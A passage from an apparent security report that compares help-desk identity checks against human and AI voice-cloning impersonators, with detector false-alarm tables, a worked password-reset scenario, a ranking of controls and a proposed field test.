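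| Error rate | AI calls flagged (of 10) | Human calls flagged (of 9,990) | Alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6%, newest detector | 9.8 | 162 | 94% |
| 8.3%, original recordings | 9.2 | 827 | 99% |
| 25.1%, heavy compression | 7.5 | 2,511 | 99.7% |

If the detector caught nine of the ten AI calls, it could wrongly flag only about one human caller in 1,100 for half of its alarms to be correct. A stricter setting would reduce false alarms but miss more AI calls.

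False alarms matter less if the only consequence is a callback. At an error rate of 1.6%, the help desk would make about 172 extra callbacks a month, or roughly nine hours of work. But even a perfect detector would let through every human attacker, and it would flag honest people who speak through a synthetic voice because of a disability. If the help desk has time to call back for every reset, the detector adds little.

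### One reset request under two procedures

Suppose a caller tells a help desk that she is Dana from payroll, her phone is broken, and she needs a new one enrolled before salaries go out. Her request resembles the real ones in the HC3 alert.

Under a weak procedure, the worker asks for Dana's employee number, the last four digits of her Social Security number and her manager's name. A human caller reads the answers from notes and an AI agent from a file. If the file lacks the manager's name, the agent may invent one, as ViKing did for its chief executive, and fail the check, whereas a careful person would have stalled. Otherwise both callers pass. The worker enrols the attacker's phone during the call, and nobody notifies the real Dana.

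A strong procedure changes what the worker is able to do:

| Step | Human caller | AI caller |
|---|---|---|
| The worker ends the call and rings Dana's number on file | Fails if the real Dana answers | Fails in the same way |
| If Dana does not answer, the worker rings her manager, who must speak to her in person or on a known line | Could have misled the manager earlier | Could have done so too, in Dana's cloned voice |
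| The software keeps the enrolment form locked until the worker records a completed check | Cannot talk the worker past it | Cannot talk the worker past it |
| Dana receives notices at two addresses, and the new phone gets no payroll access for a day | Must hope that she misses both | Must hope the same |

An attacker who has taken over Dana's number would pass the first step. A check for a recent SIM change might reveal the takeover, and the delay gives Dana another chance to object. The procedure can still fail, but the attacker must now succeed at several separate deceptions.

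The two callers differ mainly in how many attempts they can make. A person might impersonate ten employees in an afternoon, while software could impersonate 500. Each extra call is another chance to get in under the weak procedure, but the strong one also makes the help desk call the real employee, who requested nothing, so staff would soon notice a large campaign. The callbacks would also swamp the help desk, and managers would need to resist dropping the procedure to clear the queue.

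### How the controls compare

In the table, "transfers" means that a control should work about as well against AI callers as against human ones, though both may find it easy to beat.

| Control | Against AI callers | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Callback to a number on file | Transfers | Weak: official advice, with tests only of a way around it |
| Out-of-band approval or code | In part | Moderate: human callers have beaten it in real attacks |
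| Second approver | In part | Weak: official advice and the IRS managers' mistakes |
| In-person visit | Transfers | Weak: official advice and hospital practice |
| Video call | In part | Weak: official advice and one large fraud |
| Waiting period with notices | Transfers | Very weak: reasoning only |
| Agreed code word | In part | Very weak: volunteers' suggestions |
| Passkey or security key | Transfers | Strong on the technology, untested with live callers |
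| Access only from known devices | Transfers | Weak: one incident |
| Personal questions | Fails | Strong: human callers have passed them in attacks and tests |
| Recognising a voice | Fails | Moderate: listening experiments and one small call study |
| Voice biometrics | Fails | Moderate: an official ban for logins and the known ability to clone voices |
| Staff judgement of manner | Fails | Moderate: listening experiments and real breaches |
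| Caller-ID authentication | In part | Weak: clear technical limits, little evidence on fraud |
| Synthetic-speech detector | In part | Moderate: laboratory tests, none on live calls |

A field test is still needed in which human and AI callers ask the same real help desks to reset dummy accounts. Researchers would randomly assign each request to the current procedure, a callback that staff could waive, or a callback that the software enforced. They would count completed resets and genuine employees turned away, and measure the time each honest caller lost. The callers would need permission to prepare as criminals do, including by phoning the manager beforehand.

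The strongest procedure would need the most test calls, because its failures should be rare. If none of $n$ independent fraudulent requests succeeds, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. After 300 test calls without a failure, the rate could therefore still be 1%, and an attacker making 500 independent calls would almost certainly get in at that rate. After 3,000 test calls without a failure, the upper limit on that attacker's chance would be about 39%.
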